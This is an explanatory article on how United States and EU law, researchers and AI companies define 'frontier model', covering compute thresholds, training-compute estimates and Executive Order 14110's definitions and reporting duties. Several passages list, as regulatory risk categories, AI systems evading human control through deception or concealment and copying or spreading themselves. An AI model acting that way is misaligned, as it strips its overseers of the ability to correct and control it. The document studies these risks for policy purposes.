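# Defining "frontier model" in law: Executive Order 14110, the EU AI Act, and industry and research usage compared

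## What a legal definition does, and the technical terms it uses

AI researchers and companies ordinarily use "frontier model" to mean an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have attached special duties to such models, reasoning that the most advanced ones bring risks that smaller and older ones do not. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) lists reporting, capability testing and incident monitoring among those duties. Each government has had to define which models the duties apply to, and the definitions use different terms and cover different models.

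Suppose a statute required every developer of a "frontier model" to report its safety tests but did not define the term. A company whose newest model ranked sixth on the public leaderboards would not know whether it had to report. It might pay for testing that the law did not require, or stay silent and face a penalty. The enforcing agency would not know which companies it could pursue, and a court would have to decide what the term meant after the fact. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes harm both to companies, which comply too much or too little by mistake, and to the public, which gets more litigation, more expensive enforcement and less protection.

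A legal definition replaces a word's ordinary meaning with a test. In a statute, the defined term is shorthand for a longer phrase in another section, so the everyday sense of "frontier" has little effect on which models the law covers. A model can remain a frontier model in law after engineers consider it outdated, and a strikingly new model may not qualify.

### Rules, standards and proxies

Laws can set limits with a bright-line rule or a standard, and California's speed laws use both. Under the California Vehicle Code's *Section 22349* (2024), nobody may drive on a highway at more than 65 miles per hour, with one stated exception. This is a bright-line rule, because a fixed number decides the case and an officer needs only a speed reading to apply it. Section 22350 instead forbids any speed "greater than is reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road. This is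 a standard, a description that somebody has to interpret on the facts of each case. Similarly, a law that covers every model above a stated number of training operations uses a rule, while one that covers "the most advanced models" uses a standard.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. Lawmakers set a rule's content before anyone acts, while an adjudicator sets a standard's content afterwards. A rule therefore tends to cost more to write, while a standard costs more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for the court that later judges them. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can find out more cheaply what it requires.

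The difference between a rule and a standard is one of degree. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of a ban on releasing hazardous substances into the water supply. The ban is a rule if the law lists the substances and a standard if it says only "hazardous". But if everybody expects the judge to rely on a particular government study of those substances, the word "hazardous" works almost as a list would. An AI regulator would likewise make its "most advanced" standard more like a rule if it published the tests and scores it would use to apply it.

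Lawmakers who set a numerical threshold need something they can measure, and that is rarely the thing that worries them. They therefore use a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for one that is hard to measure. A speed limit, for example, uses speed as a proxy for danger. The fit is never exact. A 65 mph limit is over-inclusive when it catches a driver doing 70 on an empty, dry road at noon, and under-inclusive when it allows a driver to do 60 in thick fog. The legal philosopher Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, observes that a minimum driving age of sixteen also errs in both directions. On his account, a rule counts as a rule only to the extent that officials follow it even when the fit is poor. If they set it aside whenever following it would not serve its purpose, they are treating it as a rule of thumb.

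Schauer adds, with some hesitation, that a rule that covers too much may be easier to correct than one that covers too little. A restaurant that admits a well-behaved guide dog despite its "no dogs" rule seems to assert less authority than one that reads the rule to cover bears and pigs. By the same reasoning, an agency might leave alone a harmless model that exceeds a threshold, but it would have a weaker claim to pursue a dangerous model below it.

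Poorly chosen proxies have undermined technology laws before. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, describes two cases. In 2011, Nevada regulated driverless cars with a definition so broad that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. The U.S. Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was too narrow. Congress wrote it with digital tape recorders in mind and left recordings on computer drives outside a key definition. A court then held that the Act did not cover an early MP3 player, and the Act was obsolete less than six years after it passed.

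A proxy that works at first can also become outdated. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines exceeding 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers soon passed that speed. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the threshold was raised to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996, and 85,000 million by the end of 2000, after three changes in one year. By then buyers could link many machines that were not subject to export controls into a cluster faster than most supercomputers, yet the measure stayed in force until 2006.

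How quickly a government can revise such a number depends partly on whether a legislature put it in a statute or an agency put it in a regulation. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, agencies can usually amend their definitions more easily and bring more expertise to them, while statutory definitions have greater democratic legitimacy and are open to fewer legal challenges. A legislature can combine the two approaches by enacting a general definition and authorizing an agency to fill in and update the details.

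The favored proxy for AI models is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for the risk lawmakers fear. How well compute predicts capability is an empirical question.

### Rebuttable presumptions

Lawmakers can set a numerical threshold and still allow for cases where it gives the wrong result. Besides its flat maximum, California has prima facie speed limits. If such a limit is 25 miles per hour and a driver does 32, the California Vehicle Code's *Section 22351* (2024) makes that speed unlawful unless the driver establishes, by competent evidence, that it did not violate the "reasonable or prudent" standard at that time and place. In a rebuttable presumption like this one, the authority proves a simple fact (the speed), and the law then treats a second fact that is harder to prove (that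 the driving was unsafe) as true until the driver shows otherwise.

The same section also makes a speed within the limit lawful unless somebody clearly proves that it broke the general standard. The limit determines who has to prove what, but the general standard still decides a contested case.

Applied to AI, a presumption of this kind would treat a model above a compute threshold as regulated unless its developer brought evidence that it should not be. The developer would have real room to argue if it could show that the model is weak despite the compute used, but if it could only show that the operations were miscounted, the presumption would in practice be a bright-line rule.

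### How developers make a model

The models at issue are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce more of it. Each contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns input into output. Training is the process of adjusting these numbers. The training text is split into tokens, short units that may be a whole word or part of one.

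The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large and varied body of text. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes the aim as a generalizable capability, which is the starting point for later techniques. A foundation model is a model that has had this kind of broad training and that people can adapt to many different tasks.

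Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. According to the same taxonomy, specializing a model in one task usually makes it lose some breadth. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring process rewards the better attempts, and training adjusts the parameters so that similar attempts become more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check that a proof is valid or that code runs.

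Distillation transfers ability from one model to another by training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites work in which researchers fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. It also notes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher. Distillation is awkward for lawmakers when a student costs little to train and performs nearly as well as an expensive teacher. The student is one type of derived model, a model made from another by fine-tuning, distillation, compression (shrinking the model to make it cheaper to run) or merging (combining the parameters of several models).

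Inference is running a trained model to answer a request. It does not change the model's parameters, but it uses compute, and some recent models improve their answers by first working through a problem at length. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a preprint that argues for a strong thesis, claims that a smaller model with enough inference compute can beat a larger one on reasoning tasks. A threshold based on training compute would not reflect that advantage.

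Some developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. Others release a model with open weights, which means they publish the parameters for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or fine-tune the model, and the original developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures how fast the beads move. Training compute is the same however long the operations take. Completing 10^26 of them would take more than 3,000 years on one chip that performs 10^15 operations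 per second, but about eleven and a half days on a hundred thousand such chips at full speed.

The caret marks an exponent, which is the number of tens multiplied together. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26. The second number is ten times the first, so a developer at 10^25 has done only a tenth of the computation needed to reach 10^26.

For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the standard estimate is

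C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A text that the model goes through twice counts twice in D.

The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction. It multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter for each token, or 2N. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. This takes two calculations, each about the same size as the forward pass, one to trace the error back through the model's layers and one to find how much each parameter contributed to it. These add 4N, so the total is 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens. The estimate leaves out some smaller calculations, including part of the work of relating the tokens in a passage to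 one another, which grows with the length of the passage.

For a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 10 trillion training tokens (10^13), the estimate is 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half of 10^25. Compute grows with the product of model size and data, so the developer could reach 10^26 by making each about four times as large. A developer chooses N and D before training starts, so it can predict whether the model will cross a threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that a developer can generally measure capabilities only once the model exists.

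Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which contains many groups of parameters, the "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N in the formula is the number of active parameters, those used for a given token. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and 20 trillion training tokens, the correct estimate is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 1.2 × 10^26, twenty times as much, and wrongly place the model above both 10^25 and 10^26.

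The formula fits pretraining best. Fine-tuning all the parameters adds roughly 6N operations for each token of new data. Reinforcement learning uses about 2N operations for each token the model generates in its attempts, and about 6N for each token it then trains on. A legal threshold therefore needs to specify which stages count toward the total.

### The model, the system and the company

A model is a file of parameters and the code that runs them. People use it as part of a system, which adds an interface, instructions, filters and often tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Sexton gives OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw as examples of agentic platforms, which connect a model to a computer so that it can carry out tasks there. Such a platform may or may not run on a frontier model. He expects rules written for models not to cover these systems, although the systems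 pose risks of their own.

Several companies may be involved in a model and the system built on it. One might train the model and publish its weights, another might fine-tune it for banks, and a third might build the result into a product. Some laws apply a test to the company, such as one based on annual revenue, as well as to the model. A law that defines only the model still has to specify which of the three companies has the legal duty.

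## How researchers and companies use "frontier model"

"Foundation model" entered AI policy before "frontier model". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Stanford University, introduced the earlier term for models with broad training and many possible uses. Its examples included Google's language model BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3.

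The Stanford group explained why it rejected the existing names. "Language model" was too narrow, because the same approach worked on images and protein sequences. "General-purpose model" did not convey that the model is unfinished and that someone has to adapt it. "Pretrained model" described a technique but not how far AI research had come to depend on it. The word "foundation" also implied a risk, since a flaw in the model can pass to every product that developers build from it.

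This definition sets no minimum for size or ability. BERT met it in 2021 and would still meet it today, although far stronger models exist. The term was still adopted in federal bills, Biden administration executive orders and California's SB 53, according to *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislative staff. A law aimed at only the few most capable models therefore has to add a further condition, and in 2023 "frontier" became the usual word for that condition.

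In earlier use, "frontier AI" meant little more than "cutting-edge" and had no particular connection with danger. Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, searched news and academic databases and found the phrase from about 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018, for example, China Daily reported that China's science minister wanted to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues".

### Frontier as danger

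The connection with danger came in July 2023. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put public safety at severe risk. The 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, and the paper notes that they did not all endorse every claim in it. They gave four examples of a sufficiently dangerous capability:

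- enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each individual
- carrying out cyberattacks that cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control through deception

*Frontier AI Regulation* says "could possess" rather than "possess" so that safety duties begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Developers cannot reliably predict which abilities will emerge from training, and tests may miss some that do. According to the paper, no deployed model appeared to have dangerous capabilities in mid-2023, but regulators should assume that the next generation might. The category therefore had no confirmed members at the time and was mostly a prediction about future models.

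Anderljung and colleagues limited their definition to foundation models, which excludes narrow systems, even very dangerous ones. They describe an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules. It proposed more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. That system is not frontier AI under the paper's definition, but a foundation model that somebody could fine-tune to do the same work would be. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws should deal with the narrow system, because the harm from a tool built to find poisons is intended or at least foreseeable.

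The authors conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation, and they disagreed about whether danger was the right test. Some preferred to define frontier development as work aimed at new and broad capabilities, whether or not anyone has shown these to be dangerous. One way to apply that idea would be to cover models trained with more compute than any system already deployed. A regulator could then decide which projects to look at without first assessing how dangerous each one was.

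### Frontier as rank

Most later descriptions of a frontier model compare it with its contemporaries. On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The commitments about particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The models listed for comparison included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2.

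Five days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defines frontier models as large machine-learning models that can handle many kinds of task and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition stops applying to a model once it is released, because the model is then an existing model and cannot exceed its own capabilities. Yet the Forum opened membership to organizations that "develop and deploy" frontier models, so its founders presumably meant something looser.

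*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because "match" is enough, the leading models of the time qualify, and the paper mentions those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The definition excludes powerful systems that perform a narrower range of tasks, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

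Only weeks earlier, in September 2023, the same government had used the term for models that could threaten public safety. It did so when explaining why its Foundation Model Taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Nerlich shows that the explanation closely followed a July blog post by three people who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. By the time of the summit, the term referred to models level with the market leaders.

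Companies reused the summit wording in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which they made at a second summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. The text in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) drops "today's" and extends the definition to "models or systems". "Today's most advanced models" could refer to those of October 2023, in which case every new model that reached GPT-4's level would join the category. Without "today's", the natural reading is that the standard is whichever models are most advanced at the time.

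None of these wordings specifies how many models count as "the most advanced", or which of their capabilities a new model has to match. Anderljung and colleagues quote a definition from another paper that partly answers this. Under it, a model must be close to or above the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and must also differ from other models in scale, design or its mix of abilities, so a near copy of a leading model would not qualify. Somebody would still have to choose which models to include in the average.

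In May 2026 Sexton, who defines frontier models as the most advanced at a given time, listed seven, each from a different company. The list included Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4 alongside GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. If all models had been ranked on a single scale, the list could easily have included two or three from one company and none from another.

### Frontier as size

Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a large database of AI models, needed a definition it could apply to hundreds of models, including old ones with few comparable test results. In a 2024 analysis of how fast training compute was growing, it classified models as frontier if they were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. A model's status is fixed at release, so one that made the top ten in 2019 is still a frontier model in the data. This makes it easy to draw a trend line through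 the largest models of each year. But a model ranked eleventh by compute would not count, even if it outperformed all ten above it.

These tests give different results for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The table applies each test to the model as it stood that autumn.

| Wording | What it measures | Was GPT-4 a frontier model in autumn 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Danger: could have capabilities that pose severe risks | Probably not, on the authors' view of deployed models |
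| White House commitments | Rank: more powerful than the named models | No, because GPT-4 was one of the named models |
| Frontier Model Forum | Rank: exceeds the most advanced existing models | No, on a literal reading |
| UK summit paper | Rank: matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Yes |
| Seoul commitments | Rank: the same test, for models or systems | Yes, if the later wording is applied to 2023 |
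| Epoch AI | Size: top ten by training compute at release | Yes |

The tests also give different results as a model ages. A model that can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen is a frontier model under the danger test, and it remains one after better models appear because it still has that ability. Under the rank test, it eventually stops counting as one. A size test can exclude a small model distilled from a strong one because it used too little compute, even if it matches the leading models on many tasks.

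Even under the danger test, whether a model counts as frontier can change over time. Anderljung and colleagues call frontier AI a "dynamic category" because society's defenses may improve. For example, a model's advice on building a virus would be less of a threat if laboratories that make DNA to order reliably screened every request.

### What company safety frameworks use instead

Companies rely less on the word "frontier" in their safety rules than in their public statements. Sixteen firms agreed at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks stating what levels of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models below them, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). If they could not, they would in the most extreme cases "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories included Microsoft, Amazon, Meta,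 France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.

In their frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie safeguards to capability thresholds, levels of tested or expected ability in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

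Thorough testing takes time, so each company also needs a rule for when to do it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. One trigger was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The other was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework applied to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards did not already cover.

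Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore measured progress against models they had already tested. A competitor's release could not trigger an assessment or remove the need for one, and neither company had to decide whether its model ranked among the world's best. The weakness of this approach is that the company sets the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and can rewrite the framework. All three companies have revised their frameworks more than once, so a law that adopted one company's thresholds would have to specify the version.

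### Objections to the word

Some critics think governments should not use the term at all. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, calls for rejecting "so-called 'frontier AI'". Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, point out that settlers and politicians described the American West as empty land open to whoever arrived first, which helped to excuse the seizure of land from the people who already lived there. Gold miners in 1840s California trespassed on public land and were still allowed to stake private claims to what they found. Sanders and Schneier see the same attitude in AI companies that train models on copyrighted work and hope the law will not catch up. They argue that the metaphor makes growth seem harmless, when it harms low-paid data workers and other people.

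Sanders and Schneier offer little evidence that the word "frontier" has made anyone more permissive, though the history is a good reason to be careful with the metaphor. Since 2023, policy documents have mostly used the word when proposing more regulation. Nerlich noticed this reversal in the July 2023 definition, where a word that had suggested bold exploration came closer to signaling danger. She compares it to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit.

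Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in events around the Bletchley summit, objected that the government had let industry set the agenda. He said that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Nerlich's search shows that the phrase was in use by 2018. Stilgoe's case was stronger on industry influence. Several OpenAI employees co-wrote the July 2023 paper, which OpenAI also published on its website, and within about two months a government taskforce had adopted the name and a close version of the definition.

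Critics in this group worry that attention to hypothetical disasters displaces work on present problems such as biased policing software and workers' rights. In *Frontier AI, power and the public interest*, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues also argue that the policy initiatives of this period produced little of substance despite the rhetoric of historical transformation. The results, they say, were mainly voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch safety institutes.

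*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends "frontier AI" as very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that governance should not stop at those models. Anderljung and colleagues likewise describe frontier regulation as one part of a wider policy that should urgently address the risks of existing AI. Researchers and regulators need a short name for this changing group of models, and replacing "frontier" would not settle which models to include. Still, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, observes that terms and metaphors can affect both policy agendas and how well laws can be enforced.

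### Why a relative term is hard to enforce

Researchers can use a relative term like "frontier model" because they can state a date and list the models they mean. A relative term also suits a voluntary pledge, because the company interprets its own promise, faces no statutory penalty for a lenient interpretation, and does not have to renegotiate the text each time a better model appears.

A statute that used the Seoul wording would cause more trouble. Suppose it required developers to report serious incidents if their models "match or exceed" the most advanced models. Company A releases the best model in March, and Company B releases a much better one in June. Company A's duty to report may then end, even though its model has the same users and can do the same harm as before.

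When Company B started training, it could not have known whether its model would match the leading models on release, since that depended on what its competitors were building in secret. Anderljung and colleagues consider it important that a developer can tell before building a model whether the rules will apply, because those rules may cover development as well as release.

A model's rank can also change when no new model has been released. The UK government points out that better prompts, tools and supporting software can improve a finished model cheaply, and that many people outside the original developer can do this. A model could enter the legal category months after its release because a customer found a better way to use it.

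Lawmakers still have reason to want a definition that updates itself, because updating one through a new rule is slow. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports estimates from several U.S. agencies that a new rule takes between six months and more than four years. The Food and Drug Administration estimates internally that its rules take 3.5 years on average. Small changes may take less time, and an agency can skip some or all of the usual public consultation for good cause, such as an emergency.

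They also identify an existing law that works by comparison. A generic drug can qualify for a lighter review if the company shows that the drug is sufficiently similar to an approved one. The comparison works because the approved drug stays the same and the regulator already has a file on it. A "most advanced models" test would compare a model with a changing set of rival models whose details are largely secret.

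Even an agency that published reference models and passing scores could not simply tie its regulation to an outside standard that changes over time, because, as Van Arsdale and Frazier explain, a federal regulation has to specify which version of a technical standard it adopts. Congress has more freedom. Its statutory definition of "drug", for example, includes future versions of the United States Pharmacopoeia. The EU AI Act keeps a comparison with the "most advanced" models but adds a numerical presumption.

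Anderljung and colleagues discuss two other ways to draw the line, without recommending either. One is to exempt every model the regulator expects to be weaker than one already shown to be safe. The regulated group would shrink as evidence accumulated. But it is hard to predict which of two models will be stronger when one has more compute and the other a better algorithm.

"Frontier AI Regulation" also considers defining frontier models by a fixed amount of training compute, which a developer can predict before training. It gives 10^26 FLOP as an example and estimates that this much compute cost nearly $100 million or more in 2023, which would clearly exempt small companies and university laboratories. Because algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, so the paper suggests that the threshold could fall by a formula linked to benchmark results,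 much as American law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. Three months after the paper appeared, Executive Order 14110 used 10^26 operations as its interim threshold for general-purpose models, without such a formula.

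## Executive Order 14110 and the "dual-use foundation model"

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Most of the order dealt with uses of AI, from hiring to health care, and only a small part concerned the most capable models, which it called "dual-use foundation models". In trade law, dual-use goods have both civilian and military applications. The order defines "dual-use" only as part of the whole term.

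Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" by the abilities that make a model dangerous. Section 4.2 required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. The definition and the threshold did not always cover the same models.

### The definition in section 3(k)

A model had to meet every part of the definition. Its training data had to be broad, which followed the Stanford group's idea of a foundation model and excluded specialized systems such as the drug-discovery program that proposed chemical weapons. The model also had to be of a kind that "generally uses self-supervision", meaning training in which the correct answers come from the data itself, as in next-token prediction, where nobody has to label the text. The word "generally" allowed for later training by other methods, such as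 reinforcement learning.

The model also had to be applicable across a wide range of contexts and contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". On a natural reading of "contain", all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model count, including those inactive for a given token. A model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, would therefore meet the parameter requirement.

The last element concerns danger. The model had to perform at a high level, or be "easily modified" to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. Section 3(k) gives three examples:

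- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks on many kinds of target by finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or concealment

Anderljung and colleagues had listed all three dangers in July 2023, along with tailored disinformation, which the order leaves out. The order introduces its examples with "such as", so another sufficiently serious danger could still have counted.

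The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, had doubts about the third example, the evasion of human control. The *Glossary* in its 2024 report on models with open weights calls this an "as-yet speculative risk". NTIA thought such harm would probably require abilities beyond those of any system known at the time.

Under the final sentence of section 3(k), a model stays in the category even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse. For example, a company that trains a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents cannot use those refusals to avoid the definition if the model can still answer once someone removes the refusal training. This rule makes the most sense for open-weight models because, as NTIA notes, people who download a model can remove superficial safeguards. The drawback is that a developer with very good safeguards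 has the same legal status as one with none.

### "Easily modified" and "tens of billions"

Section 3(k) sets no test for whether a model is easy to modify and names no one to judge. Fine-tuning that costs $500 is presumably easy, but fine-tuning that costs $500,000 may not be. A change that is simple for a graduate student in machine learning may be impossible for an untrained person. Access matters too, since anyone can alter a model with open weights, while only the developer and customers it allows to fine-tune the model can alter a closed one. "High levels of performance" also needs a comparison, perhaps with an expert or with an amateur using a search engine.

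No developer could have settled these questions before training. Afterwards, it could fine-tune its own model on harmful material and measure the result. If the model became dangerous, the developer would know that the definition applied, but a failed attempt would not rule this out, because a more skilled team might succeed. In Kaplow's terms, "easily modified" is a standard, and no agency or court ever had to decide what it meant.

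There was still a good reason to include "could be easily modified", because a definition limited to what a model already does would have missed one that needs only a few hours of fine-tuning to become dangerous. But the phrase might cover almost any large open-weight model if read adversarially, which makes it a poor trigger for a legal duty.

The parameter floor is imprecise because "tens of billions" could start at 10 billion or at 20 billion. A model with 12 billion parameters might or might not qualify. The floor also dates quickly, because it measures size rather than ability. Developers can make a small model more capable by training it for longer, giving it better data, or distilling it from a stronger one. As these methods improve, a model with 8 billion parameters can match the abilities of an older model several times as large, yet it stays outside the definition however dangerous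 it becomes. The Commerce Department could revise the technical conditions for reporting, but section 4.2 gave it no power to change the floor in section 3(k).

The parameter floor made almost no difference for the largest language models, because a model that crossed the compute threshold through pretraining would almost certainly be well above the floor. By the formula C = 6ND, a dense model with 20 billion parameters would need more than 800 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, about forty times the 20 trillion tokens in the earlier mixture-of-experts example.

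### The compute tests in section 4.2

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. The Secretary also had to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. In the meantime, the reporting duty applied to:

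- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- any model trained primarily on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 such operations
- any computing cluster in a single datacenter with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training and network links of over 100 gigabits per second

The order also counted integer operations, which are calculations on whole numbers, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching to a different number format.

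The threshold for models trained on biological sequence data, such as the strings of letters that represent DNA and proteins, was a thousand times lower than the general one. Section 4.2 does not explain the difference, but specialized biological models are usually far smaller than general language models, and one could be dangerous at a scale that would be trivial for a chatbot. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), one existing model already appeared to exceed the lower threshold.

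The word "primarily" left a gap between the two model thresholds. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations on data that was 40 percent biological sequences would probably not have met the biological threshold, because most of its data was something else. It also would not have met the general threshold, which was twice as high as the compute it used.

The cluster test covered computing facilities even if nobody had used them to train a large model. The hundred thousand chips in the earlier example would exactly meet the order's capacity threshold and could finish a run of 10^26 operations in less than two weeks. A cluster a fifth as large could do the same work in under two months, and its owner would not have to report it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) therefore predicted that the test would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models, but described it as useful for identifying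 the companies that regulators would need to deal with.

A separate provision directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Under the interim test, a model met this description if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the kind described above.

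### How the government arrived at 10^26

Section 4.2 gives no reason for choosing 10^26, and the research papers that discuss the order describe the threshold's effect without explaining the choice. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes the threshold as "designed to capture future developments in AI" and notes that no publicly known model met it. The closest known precedent is *Frontier AI Regulation*, which gave the same number as an example three months before the order. The timing makes it plausible that officials took the figure from that paper or from the same discussions, but does not prove it.

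Because no model had crossed the threshold, companies had notice before the duty affected a finished product, and the government could learn about the next generation of models while developers were still planning them. This fits Anderljung and colleagues' view that the next generation might be dangerous even if the current one was not. But the threshold was a forecast, and nobody could check whether it separated dangerous models from safe ones because there were no models above it to examine.

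According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold by July 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still identified none. These findings cover public information about trained models, but companies also had to report plans for a run of that size, which the public might not have heard about.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls three assumptions behind such thresholds problematic: that training compute can be reliably measured or reported, that the threshold separates high-risk systems from others, and that it will stay useful as the field advances. The Secretary's duty to update the conditions addressed only the third, and the order did not specify when or in which direction the threshold should change.

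### Models that met one test but not the other

Training a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the standard formula, roughly a sixteenth of the threshold. If a little fine-tuning would enable the model to give competent guidance on making a pathogen, it would meet every part of section 3(k), but its developer would have had nothing to report under the interim test.

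The opposite case is a weather-forecasting model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It would fail the definition because it has one use and no obvious connection with weapons, but it would exceed the threshold, which applied to "any model". A small model of protein sequences is a more realistic example. With 1 billion parameters, it would fall below the parameter floor, and it would probably also fail the requirements for broad data and wide applicability. Its developer would still have had to report, because training it with 2 × 10^23 operations would exceed the biological threshold.

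The word "potential" in section 4.2 partly explains the mismatch, since the government could ask about a model before knowing whether it was dangerous. For reporting purposes, however, the interim test was a bright-line rule rather than a rebuttable presumption. The order gave developers no procedure for showing that a model above the threshold was harmless, and officials did not have to show that a model was dangerous before requiring a report.

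Section 3(k) had more influence on the order's other tasks. For instance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to write guidelines to help developers test AI systems, "especially" dual-use foundation models. A vague definition can work in voluntary guidance because nobody faces a penalty for misjudging whether a model meets it.

### What companies had to report

Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training of dual-use foundation models, including how they protected that work from physical intrusion and cyberattack. They also had to report who owned and possessed the model weights and how they secured them.

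The remaining reports concerned red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and harmful behavior. Companies had to provide the results of tests based on NIST's guidance and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives. Until that guidance existed, they had to report any red-teaming on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. Owners of large clusters had to report their clusters' location and computing power.

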